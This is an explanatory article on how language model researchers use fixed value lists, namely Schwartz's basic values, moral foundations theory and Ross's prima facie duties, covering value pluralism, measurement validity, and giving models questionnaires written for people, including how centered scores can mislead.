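# Fixed lists of values in language model research: Schwartz's basic values, moral foundations and Ross's duties

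## Value pluralism and the step from a theory to a list

A value taxonomy is a fixed, named list of values or duties that someone draws up before looking at any particular case. Researchers who work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use such lists to describe the values in a model's answers and sometimes to change them. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed a list of ten basic values, which are motivational goals such as benevolence and power. Moral foundations theory, also from psychology, posits a handful of intuitive moral concerns such as care and loyalty. The philosopher W. D. Ross listed prima facie duties, considerations that count toward an act being required but can be outweighed by others. Researchers often justify using these lists by appealing to value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce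 to one.

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to name the values at stake in everyday situations. Their running example is lying to spare a friend's feelings. Honesty opposes the lie, the friend's well-being supports it, and economic well-being is irrelevant. Sorensen and colleagues use "relevance" for whether a value bears on the situation and "valence" for whether it supports or opposes the action.

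A monist about value thinks that there is only one ultimate value. If that value is pleasure, honesty matters only because it tends to bring pleasure about, and whether to tell the lie depends on how much pleasure each choice would produce. A pluralist thinks that honesty and a friend's well-being are different values, and that neither reduces to the other or to a higher value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) calls a "supervalue". Pluralists appeal to the regret that can follow a choice. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that someone who chose rightly can still reasonably regret the option they gave up. That is odd if the two options were quantities of one thing, since it makes little sense to regret getting more of it. If honesty is a value in its own right, the liar has lost something even when the lie was the right choice. But pluralists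 then have to explain how such different values compare, which is much easier for a monist.

Either a monist or a pluralist can write a list of several values. Nearly everyone accepts that many different things are good, including G. E. Moore, who thought they are all good because they have more or less of a single property, goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry classes this as non-foundational pluralism, in which there are several values at the level of choice but only one underneath. Ross is a foundational pluralist, because he thought his duties have nothing in common that would explain them all. A single name can also cover several values, as "well-being" may be shorthand for pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. A monist can advise people to deliberate with a list of values if that works better than aiming directly at the single underlying value, and a researcher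 can give a language model ten values to reason with for the same reason.

Pluralism also doesn't determine which values belong on the list. The philosopher Blum notes that pluralists disagree about how many fundamental values there are and which ones they are, and some accept only a few very general ones. Getting from the theory to a list of ten requires the further claim that these ten are the basic ones, which needs its own evidence.

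### Conflict within a person and disagreement between people

The word "pluralism" can also mean that different people hold different values. Such differences can exist without conflict between one person's own values, as in the case of the lie, and that conflict can exist without them. If everyone in a town cared about honesty and kindness to exactly the same degree, the residents would never disagree, but each would still be torn about lying to a friend. In a town split between people who care only about pleasure and people who care only about obedience to God, there would be plenty of disagreement, even though each resident would have only one basic value.

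Writers on AI easily shift between two ideas, conflict among the values one person faces and disagreement between people. In the abstract of *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen and colleagues define value pluralism as the view that several correct values can stand in tension, but in their introduction they explain it through two people who decide differently because they value different things. Philosophers also hold that value pluralism does not imply relativism, the view that all value systems are equally true. The subject here is a single person choosing among several basic values. Disagreement between people is relevant only where researchers use a list to describe groups.

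That disagreement is, however, what most work on "pluralistic alignment" is about. (Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system act in accordance with human intentions and values.) Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, introduce the topic as the question of whose values a model should follow. The standard division into three forms comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

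- An Overton-pluralistic model lays out the whole range of reasonable answers, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, and leaving things alone.
- A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies, for instance one that puts access for people with limited mobility first.
- A distributional model gives each answer about as often as a reference population does, so that if half the residents want broad expansion, half of its answers favor it.

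Value lists fit most naturally into the steerable form, since Sorensen and colleagues count particular values among the perspectives a developer might steer a model toward. The distributional form doesn't need them, and it shows how much the two senses of pluralism differ. If 70% of people would tell the lie, a model that endorses it 70% of the time matches the population perfectly. But that figure doesn't show that honesty also counted against the lie for the people who would tell it.

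### Incommensurability and context dependence

Incommensurability is the lack of a common scale for two values or options. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that philosophers use the word for a mix of loosely related ideas, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* separates two of them. On the weaker reading, a person can say that honesty matters more than kindness in this case, but not by how much. On the stronger reading, neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Pluralists disagree about whether their view implies incommensurability.

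Context dependence means that what a value requires and how much it counts vary with the situation. Honesty may require one thing when a friend wants reassurance an hour before her wedding and another when she wants to know whether to sign a contract. In sample outputs published by Sorensen and colleagues, the same listed value, safety, opposes driving at the maximum speed of the road and supports honking ten times at a driver who has cut in.

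### Turning a value into a measurement

Researchers cannot observe a model's values directly, so they have to operationalize each value by choosing a procedure that turns the abstract idea into something they can measure or produce. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break the procedure into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark (a standard test for models), the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match exactly. For honesty the choices are much less obvious. One researcher might ask a model how far it agrees that people should always tell the truth. Another might put the model in a position where a false statement would please the user and count how often it makes one. Both could report an "honesty score", and the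 two scores could easily lead to opposite conclusions.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) follows social scientists in defining a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, can't be measured directly. In the classic test, different measures of one construct should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with measures of something else (discriminant validity). For example, two benevolence questionnaires should put a set of models in roughly the same order, and a power questionnaire should put them in a different one. When Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed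 to.

Nearly every study of this kind uses a few technical terms. A prompt is the text a model is given to respond to. A researcher can include an instruction in it, such as "answer as someone who values tradition", without changing the model itself. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Researchers often use one language model instead of human raters to grade or label the output of another, which they call "LLM-as-a-judge". About 17% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues use this method at least in part. An embedding represents a piece of text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Value Kaleidoscope* uses embeddings to remove near-duplicates when the model has produced the same value under two names.

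### Why researchers pick a ready-made list

Many researchers who study values in a model use Schwartz's list or another established one, instead of asking people what they prefer, letting a model name values freely, or writing a new list. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, argues for doing so. She reviewed a range of projects that bring pluralism into alignment and found that many were not based on any theory of pluralism, which makes it hard to say that one approach is better than another. She suggested drawing on theories such as Schwartz's and moral foundations theory instead of just asking people what they prefer or what they think helpfulness is.

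The lists are also practical to use because they are short enough for a person, or a model acting as judge, to go through every entry for every text. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which compares the morals that people and models draw from stories, used a language model to answer yes or no for each of Schwartz's ten values on 980 story morals. It cites the framework's wide use and validation across cultures as reasons for choosing it.

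The psychologists' lists also come with questionnaires. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) names the Schwartz Value Survey and the Portrait Values Questionnaire among the tools that researchers have adapted for models. Ross's duties come from a work of moral philosophy and have no accompanying questionnaire.

Researchers probably use fixed lists mainly because they make results comparable. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the results in the same ten-dimensional space as about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. This let them measure distances between models and countries. Most models were farther from their closest-matching country than any two countries were from each other. A study that let each model name its own values could not produce this comparison.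 But the distances are meaningful only if the ten dimensions measure the same things in models as in people, and using a shared space cannot by itself establish this construct validity.

Adopting an established theory leaves other choices open. In a companion paper, *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) separates decisions about what values are and how to measure them from decisions about who has the authority to decide these things. Citing Schwartz helps with the first kind of decision but hardly at all with the question of authority. She also warns of "pluralistic value-washing", where superficial appeals to pluralism hide a monist approach. A system that scores an answer on ten values and then adds the scores into a single reward would be a plausible example.

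### What 94 alignment papers assume about values

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that most alignment research has no stated theory of value. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues started from four heavily cited papers on training language models and other systems, most of them based on human preference judgments. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite those four, sorted them by citation count, discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two annotators read each paper and answered a set of questions about its view of values.

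Of the 94 papers, 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Yet 90% treat values as measurable, 53% treat them as static, and 82% use preferences as a proxy for them. Typically, a human rater or another model picks the better of two answers, and the pick counts as evidence of what people value. By contrast, Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmarks they reviewed define what they measure. The kind of paper probably explains much of the gap, because someone building a test has to say what it tests, while someone building a training method can rely on raters' choices without defining values. The sampling also matters, because papers that cite the founding work on learning from preferences will tend to be about preferences, and a sample that ends in 2024 misses recent list-based studies such as the one by Zhang and colleagues.

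Some of the percentages are also less reliable than others. Annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable and 75% of the time on whether it defines them. They agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper is monist or pluralist, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.218 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement), and 51% of the time on whether it treats values as static or dynamic, with a kappa of 0.133. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rates they tabulate average about 70%. It would be a mistake to rely on the 53% in particular.

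The wording of the form may explain some of this. Values count as dynamic if they change over time or differ between situations, so a paper on how people's values shift over the years would get the same mark as one on context dependence. For monism and pluralism, the criterion is whether a paper recognizes more than one dimension of value "which cannot be flattened". If a method trains a model with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness but adds them together, it has two values before the addition and one after, and two careful readers could well classify it differently. The paper's own account of pluralism also conflates the claim that there are several basic values with the claim that values vary between societies.

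Smart and colleagues run into the same difficulty with Schwartz, whose theory they call "ultimately monistic" on the ground that people resolve conflicts between the basic values through a hierarchy of importance. That does not follow under the usual philosophical definition of monism, because someone can rank honesty above kindness without thinking that the two are amounts of the same thing. A complete ranking is hard to reconcile with incommensurability in the stronger sense, though, and that may be closer to what they had in mind.

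## What Schwartz, the moral foundations theorists and Ross each proposed

Schwartz drew up his list to compare what people in different countries find important. The psychologists behind moral foundations theory wanted to explain why moral codes differ so much yet have so much in common. Ross wanted to know what makes an act right. Honesty has a different place in each list, so even a simple case like lying to spare a friend's feelings gets a different analysis under each.

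### Schwartz's circle of ten values

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Security and independence are values in this sense, while thirst and a preference for blue ties are not. The definition does not restrict values to morality, and his list includes pleasure, excitement and power over other people.

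The psychologist Milton Rokeach had earlier compiled a survey of 36 values from the literature, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits, but he had no theory of what kinds of value there are. Schwartz started from three things he thinks every society has to deal with: people's biological needs, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, since people can't interact smoothly or keep a group together unless they restrain impulses that might hurt others.

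The table lists the ten values in Schwartz's order. The last column shows how *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided them into nineteen.

| Value | Goal | Narrower values (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Unchanged |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Unchanged |
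| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Unchanged |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (keeping one's public image) |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that might upset others or break rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Commitment to cultural or religious customs | Tradition; humility |
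| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and concern for all people and for nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The order forms a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighboring values have similar motives, so an act that serves one tends to serve the other. For instance, power and achievement both involve social superiority and esteem. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Someone who defies an authority acts on self-direction and stimulation but against conformity. Someone who pursues personal success is likely to have less time for people who need help. Schwartz summarizes the circle with two axes. One runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism,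 benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

Schwartz (2022) points out in *Understanding values* that people pursue values that conflict on the circle, but in different acts, at different times and in different settings. An ambitious lawyer, for example, can be generous with her family on the weekend. When a single decision involves two conflicting values, Schwartz expects people to choose according to their own priorities, which differ from person to person.

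Schwartz's survey groups "honest" with "helpful" and "forgiving" among the items for benevolence. The conflict between honesty and kindness in the friend's lie therefore falls largely within a single value, and a researcher who recorded only the ten broad values could easily record benevolence on both sides.

### The surveys behind the circle

Schwartz (1992), in *Universals in the content and structure of values*, tested the theory with data from 20 countries. Respondents rated 56 specific values, such as "social power" and "forgiving", as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz then correlated the ratings and used multidimensional scaling, which maps the items so that those with similar patterns of correlation lie close together. If the theory is right, the items for each of the ten values should occupy their own region of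 the map, and the regions should follow the order of the circle.

On a map averaged over the first 36 samples, the values fell where Schwartz's theory predicted, except that tradition was outside conformity instead of beside it. Schwartz changed the theory to match, so the fit is a little less impressive than it looks. Averaging also hides differences between countries, which makes the separate samples a harder test. By 1994 Schwartz had 97 samples, with 25,863 respondents in 44 countries. All but 14 of the samples consisted of schoolteachers or university students.

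All ten values had their own regions in only 29% of these samples. The most common result, in 39%, was eight separate regions with the other two values mixed together. Values mostly mixed with their neighbors, as expected if the boundaries between them are blurry. In 84% of samples, every value either had its own region or shared one with an expected neighbor. The two broad axes appeared much more consistently, one in 96 of the 97 samples and the other in 94. The evidence for the axes is therefore very strong, much stronger than the evidence that people everywhere distinguish exactly these ten values. The order of the circle fit somewhat better in Europe and other Western countries than in East Asia and South America.

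Schwartz considered an eleventh value, spirituality, which covers goals such as inner harmony and meaning in life. He dropped it, partly because it formed a distinct region in only 42% of samples. Conformity and benevolence, which he kept, did only somewhat better at 60% and 63%, though both reach 100% if regions shared with a neighboring value are included. He also doubted that spirituality follows from the three requirements he started from.

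It is hard to establish whether Schwartz's list is missing anything else. He encouraged local researchers to add values that mattered in their cultures, and he reports in *Basic Human Values* that additions in 18 countries revealed no further basic value. This is decent evidence, but people who already had a 56-item survey in front of them may have thought mostly of similar items. Schwartz intends the ten values to cover all the core values that cultures recognize, but he accepts that nobody can test definitively whether such a set is complete.

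### A continuum with movable dividing lines

Schwartz has said from the start that the ten values are sections of a continuum. In 1992 he called his division of the circle "arbitrary" and thought a better one might replace it. In 1994 he described the dividing lines as "conceptually convenient decisions" about where one fuzzy set ends and the next begins. Schwartz and colleagues repeat an earlier comparison with the color circle, where red and yellow are plainly different but there's no fact about how many colors lie between them.

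The blurry boundaries make the values harder to measure. *Toward refining the theory of basic human values* (2012) notes that some of the ten values typically have low internal reliability, meaning that answers to the items for one value correlate weakly with each other, and that statistical tests often fail to separate neighbors such as power and achievement. Schwartz and colleagues trace both problems to the way he wrote the questionnaires. He chose varied items to cover each broad value, so the items had less in common with each other and more in common with neighboring values. Some items also meant different things in different places. "Healthy", which he had counted under security, fell far from the security region in 45% of 255 samples.

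In their 2012 revision, Schwartz and colleagues tried to fix this with narrower values and three closely matched items for each. They gave the new questionnaire to 6,059 people in 10 countries, nearly two-thirds of them students. The analysis separated all nineteen values and mostly confirmed their order.

Measuring narrower values can also reveal differences that a single security score would hide. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, people who valued the security of society were much more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, while valuing one's own safety made no difference. But Schwartz and colleagues tell researchers to choose between nineteen, ten, four or even two values, depending on the purpose.

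This makes it risky to cite Schwartz as evidence for a particular number of irreducible values. His maps show which goals people tend to rate alike, and two goals could get similar ratings from everyone without being the same value.

Schwartz has respondents rate each value separately instead of ranking the values, because ranking would force them to compare values they may experience as incommensurable, such as health and social order. But all the ratings use the same nine-point scale, so anyone analyzing them can still put the values in order. Schwartz does this himself when he describes each person as having a system of priorities.

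### Five moral foundations and several candidates

Moral foundations theory is narrower than Schwartz's theory because it covers only morality. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) present it in *Moral Foundations Theory* as an alternative to the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's view that moral development everywhere leads toward a single ideal, justice. The anthropologist Richard Shweder had found in India that people also moralize about duty to the community and about purity. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph published the first list of foundations in 2004, after comparing several accounts of human morality, including an early version of Schwartz's theory. They looked for concerns that recur in moral codes around the world and for which biologists already had an evolutionary explanation.

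- Care comes from the need to protect vulnerable children. Today baby seals and stories about distant suffering can trigger it as well.
- Fairness comes from the benefits of cooperating with partners who don't cheat. Even a vending machine that keeps the money can set it off.
- Loyalty comes from the need to form groups that hold together against rivals, and now extends to nations and sports teams.
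- Authority comes from life in hierarchies, where it paid to get along with those above and below.
- Sanctity, which some versions call purity, comes from avoiding disease. It underlies disgust at certain foods and sexual practices, and ideals such as chastity.

Graham and colleagues compare the foundations to the tongue's taste receptors, which are the same everywhere although cuisines vary. They call the foundations innate, meaning organized before experience, but expect upbringing to revise them heavily. For example, two girls may start with the same readiness to show deference. The one who often bows to elders in a traditional Hindu household will come to show it automatically, while the one in a secular American household may never learn to. The theory also holds that moral judgments are usually quick intuitions, and that people reason mostly to defend them afterward.

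Critics complained that the list was arbitrary, since it came from reading five books and articles. In response, Graham and colleagues set out five criteria for a foundation:

- People commonly use it to judge others whose actions don't affect them, for instance in gossip.
- Violations provoke fast, automatic emotional reactions.
- It is widespread across cultures, though it need not be universal.
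- There is evidence of innate preparedness, for example in infants or other primates.
- There is a plausible evolutionary model for it.

Fairness does well on all five criteria. Authority and sanctity do less well on the fourth, because by 2013 nobody had shown a readiness for authority in infants, or for sanctity in infants or other primates. Graham and colleagues keep both anyway, so a candidate does not have to meet every criterion in full.

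They also say they expect the list to change. In 2007 they offered $1,000 to anyone who could establish another foundation or show that an existing one should go. No one won the full prize, but three entries won $500 each, for proposing liberty, efficiency as opposed to waste, and ownership. Graham and colleagues compare the problem to counting planets, where astronomers had to decide which of the many objects orbiting the sun were important enough to count. The theorists have also argued among themselves about merging loyalty with authority.

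Honesty was another candidate foundation in 2013, and a strong one, because dishonesty came up more often than anything else when the researchers asked people what they felt guilty about. Deception can trigger the fairness foundation, but honesty has no foundation of its own. Someone using the original five would have to describe the friend's lie as a conflict between fairness and care, which is strange because the lie cheats nobody.

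Some psychologists think even five foundations are too many. Kurt Gray and his colleagues argue that people understand all immorality as harm, with someone who causes it and someone who suffers it. A person who objects to burning a holy book, for example, may well believe that it will harm the community. Graham and colleagues reply that this stretches "harm" to cover anything people find wrong, and they cite experiments in which moral judgments worked differently across domains. In one, intent mattered a lot when people judged an assault, but much less when they judged incest. This is reasonable evidence that the judgments involve different processes, but it can't show that there are exactly five.

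John Jost, who proposed the liberty foundation, objected that calling loyalty, authority and sanctity "moral" could legitimize blind obedience and prejudice. Graham and colleagues concede that some of their earlier writing blurred the line between describing morality and endorsing it. They say the theory is purely descriptive, and that including a foundation does not justify any judgment based on it.

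### Splitting fairness, and disputes about the questionnaire

The main change to the list since then has been to split fairness into equality and proportionality. The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire mostly measured concern for equality. People can also think it fair that those who contribute more get more, and this proportionality can require unequal shares, for instance when a team divides a bonus. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) developed a second version of the questionnaire that measures the two separately. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes the populations psychologists study most.) Using data from 25 populations, they found that the two are distinct. They kept care, loyalty, authority and purity, which makes six foundations.

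PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that liberals in the study valued equality more than conservatives did, while conservatives scored higher on proportionality. In a combined fairness score, these differences would have partly canceled out. According to the article, the researchers also caution that everyone in the 25 populations was educated enough to complete an online survey, so the study doesn't get as far beyond WEIRD samples as its title suggests.

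Researchers have disputed for longer whether the questionnaire measures the same foundations everywhere. They test this with factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. Each group should correspond to one foundation, and a question's "loading" is the strength of its connection to its group. In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*, Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) analysed responses to a short form of the original questionnaire from 30 societies. They found support for five factors, but the loadings differed between WEIRD and other cultures. If a question about chastity is closely tied to purity in one country and only loosely in another, the same purity score can mean different things in each. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that there are at least five kinds of moral concern than that average scores can be compared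 between countries.

Davis and colleagues, in *The Moral Foundations Hypothesis Does Not Replicate Well in Black Samples* (2016), found that the link between conservatism and the loyalty, authority and purity scores was weaker among Black Americans than among white Americans. This is mainly a problem for moral foundations theory's account of politics, but it is also a reason to be careful about assuming that the scores mean the same thing in different groups.

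Whether a study finds five factors or six also depends on which questions it includes. A questionnaire with hardly any questions about proportionality can't produce a proportionality factor, however much people care about it. The same applies to honesty and ownership. Factor analysis can show that a list groups its questions badly, but it is not much use for finding values that the questions don't cover.

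The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry has proposed a rival list that starts from theory instead. He sees morality as a collection of solutions to the problems of cooperation that game theorists and biologists have identified. He derives seven moral rules from them: help your family, help your group, return favors, be brave, defer to superiors, divide disputed resources fairly, and respect others' property. The list has separate entries for family and property but none for purity. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments of these seven kinds of behavior. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were positive.

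That is about as close to universal agreement as anthropology gets. But Curry and colleagues searched only for cooperative behavior, so the result shows that societies approve of cooperation and leaves open whether they also moralize about separate concerns such as purity. There is good evidence for most of the items on both lists, but no decisive evidence about which list divides morality correctly.

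### Ross's duties

Ross published his list in *The Right and the Good* (1930). It has seven kinds of prima facie duty:

- Fidelity means keeping promises. Ross includes telling the truth, because he thinks that people who enter a conversation implicitly promise not to lie.
- Reparation means making up for wrongs one has done.
- Gratitude means returning the services that others have done for one.
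- Justice means preventing or correcting a distribution of happiness that doesn't match what people deserve.
- Beneficence means making others better off.
- Self-improvement means increasing one's own virtue or knowledge.
- Non-maleficence means not harming others.

If nothing counts against keeping a promise, the prima facie duty to keep it is also the person's actual duty. Ross regretted the phrase "prima facie" because it can suggest that an outweighed duty was only apparent, so many philosophers now call such duties pro tanto. In the case of the friend, fidelity counts against the lie, and beneficence or non-maleficence counts for it. Ross's list describes this conflict more directly than either of the psychologists' lists because it places honesty and kindness under separate duties.

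Ross rejected G. E. Moore's view that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. On Moore's view the promise would have to be broken, which Ross thought plainly wrong. He agreed that a large enough difference could justify breaking a promise, as when someone misses a trivial appointment to help the victims of an accident. But he thought the person should still feel some compunction and try to make it up to whoever was left waiting. This fits the pluralists' point about regret, because the promise remains a reason even after another reason has outweighed it.

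Ross offered the list "without claiming completeness or finality for it". It contains only the duties he considered basic and leaves out many familiar obligations that derive from them. The duty to obey the law, for example, comes partly from gratitude for what one's country has provided, partly from an implicit promise, and partly from the good that laws do. Ross then reduced the seven duties to five by placing justice, beneficence and self-improvement under a general duty to produce as much good as possible. A researcher who gives a language model "Ross's seven duties" is therefore using the first version of his list.

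Ross thought that some duties usually weigh more than others. He considered the duties to keep promises, repair wrongs and repay services especially binding, and he thought that not harming people generally matters more than helping them. But he saw no formula for weighing the duties against each other in every case, so a person has to consider the situation as fully as possible and judge which duty is weightiest. Ross believed that mature people can know the general duties for certain, much as they know the axioms of mathematics, but can have only a probable opinion about whether a particular act is right.

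Critics have objected that Ross's duties are unconnected and that nothing explains why these are the ones that matter. Ross answered that it is more important for a theory to fit the facts than to be simple. Graham and colleagues defend their five foundations in almost the same way when they accuse monists of discarding whatever does not fit their theory. But the facts they have in mind are about how people make moral judgments, and they take no position on whether those judgments are correct. Ross wanted his theory to fit the considered convictions of thoughtful people, which he treated as evidence of what is right.

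### What people endorse and what they ought to do

Schwartz's surveys can't show that people ought to have the values they report. If most of his 25,863 respondents had rated power above benevolence, it would still be an open question whether they were right. Moral foundations theory has the same limit. The sanctity foundation may help explain why many people feel disgust at foreigners, but this doesn't give anyone a reason to treat foreigners worse.

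A claim about what people ought to do doesn't establish what they endorse. Ross may be right that people owe reparation for wrongs they have done, but reparation might never emerge as a separate factor in questionnaire answers. If everyone stopped feeling grateful, the psychologists would have to revise their descriptions, while Ross could say that everyone was neglecting a duty.

The two kinds of claim can still bear on each other, given a further premise. A developer who believes that a chatbot ought to respect its users' values has good reason to find out what they are. A survey can identify those values, but the developer has to argue separately that the chatbot ought to respect them. Survey evidence could also give Ross less reason to trust a conviction he found self-evident, if it turned out to be common only among educated English people of his time. He could reply that other people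 hadn't thought about it carefully enough, but he would need some independent reason to believe that.

The same gap exists for language models. A model may answer Schwartz's questionnaire as an average person would and still give bad advice. It may also reason carefully with Ross's duties without resembling the people it talks to.

| | Schwartz's basic values | Moral foundations | Ross's prima facie duties |
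|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive or normative | Descriptive | Descriptive | Normative |
| What the list contains | Goals that motivate people, moral or not | Innate sources of moral intuition | Considerations that count toward an act being required |
| Where the items come from | Three requirements of human life, then surveys | Anthropology and evolutionary theory, then experiments and questionnaires | Reflection on considered moral convictions |
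| Claim to completeness | Meant to cover all core values, though no test can settle it | None; the theorists expect the list to change | None |
| Account of conflict | Values across the circle tend to conflict; each person has their own priorities | People and cultures rely on different foundations and so disagree | No rule ranks the duties in every case; the person has to judge |

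## Giving models questionnaires written for people

The most direct way to apply Schwartz's values or the moral foundations to a language model is to give it the questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. This takes little effort, but the results depend heavily on how researchers word the prompt and score the answers.

### From a questionnaire item to a score

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire consists of short descriptions of people, and respondents rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents the 21-item version that the European Social Survey uses. This version has three items for universalism and two for each of the other nine values. One item describes a person who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and it measures power. Another describes a person who wants to help the people around them, and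 it measures benevolence. A longer version has 57 items and covers the nineteen narrower values.

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Half ask how relevant something is to judging right and wrong, and half ask how far the respondent agrees with a statement, for instance that it can never be right to kill a human being. The revised version by Atari and colleagues has 36 statements, six for each of its six foundations, answered on a scale from 1 to 5.

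With a model, the procedure usually goes like this:

1. The researcher writes a prompt with the instructions, the answer scale and one or more items. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, put all 57 portraits in a single prompt. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, asked one question at a time, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.
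2. The model returns a rating, or sometimes a refusal or a disclaimer. To prevent the latter, Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, told models never to use certain words, including "cannot", "however" and "important".
3. The researcher extracts the number, often repeats the question many times, and averages the ratings. Some developers also reveal how likely the model was to produce each digit, and then the researcher can calculate the average from a single query.
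4. The researcher averages the items that belong to each value or foundation.
5. For Schwartz's values, the researcher usually also subtracts the respondent's average rating across all items. Psychologists call this centering.

The second step makes the test different from the one people take. A person who finds a portrait meaningless can answer "Don't know" in the European Social Survey, but Aksoy's instructions require a model to pick a rating.

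### Why centered scores are relative

Some people agree with nearly everything on a questionnaire, while others rarely go above the middle of the scale. Psychologists center the scores to remove this difference. Suppose that three models answer a short questionnaire that covers five values with two items each, with these invented results:

| | Benevolence | Universalism | Security | Achievement | Power | Average |
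|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raw | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Model B, raw | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Models A and B, centered | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Model C, raw | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Model C, centered | +1.4 | +1.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −2.6 | 0 |

Models A and B get identical centered scores, although A rated everything two points higher. This is the right result if the models differ only in how they use the scale. But if all five values are less important to B, centering removes a real difference.

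Model C gave the same ratings as A except on power, yet all five of its centered scores differ from A's. If C were a later version of A, a developer looking only at centered scores might conclude that training had made the model more benevolent, even though its benevolence ratings hadn't changed.

Centered scores average zero, so some must be negative unless a respondent rates every value the same. A model can therefore have a negative score for power without rejecting it. Model A, for example, rated power 4 out of 6, or "somewhat like me".

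GESIS recommends centered scores for comparing what different people or groups prioritize, reasoning that attitudes and behavior depend on how important a value is relative to the person's other values. For studying how the values relate to each other, as in Schwartz's maps, it recommends raw scores. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object that a person's average rating also contains information, because people who rate every value low may just care less about guiding principles. They also show that centering makes the circle of values look rounder. In a review they cite of 60 studies, power correlated with agreeableness at −0.57 in studies that used centered ratings and −0.25 in studies that used raw ones.

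The moral foundations studies below all use uncentered scores, which a model's tendency to agree can inflate. Agreement raises the score on each of the 36 statements in the revised questionnaire, so a model that agreed with everything would score high on all six foundations.

### A value profile for 106 models

The largest study of Schwartz's values in language models uses questions from the World Values Survey instead of his questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues gave 106 models 242 of these questions, each in 625 invented situations that varied in economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. Asking every question once in every situation takes about 150,000 queries per model, or about 16 million for all 106. They report about 31.8 million, roughly twice as many, perhaps because they ran the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

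Zhang and colleagues matched the survey questions to Schwartz's values by having five language models label each question with the values it involves, then keeping the majority labels. One question asks how important friends are in the respondent's life. All five models assigned it to stimulation and conformity, but in Schwartz's own questionnaire, loyalty to friends belongs to benevolence. Zhang and colleagues treat unanimous labels as the most reliable, so this example casts a lot of doubt on whether the ten scores measure Schwartz's values, in people as well as in models.

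They found that the models' profiles were much more alike than those of people. They sorted the human respondents into five types. Nine of the 12 closed models they list were closest to the rarest type, which makes up 10.5% of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Changing the situation shifted the models' scores for power, stimulation and hedonism the most, and hardly affected those for universalism and benevolence.

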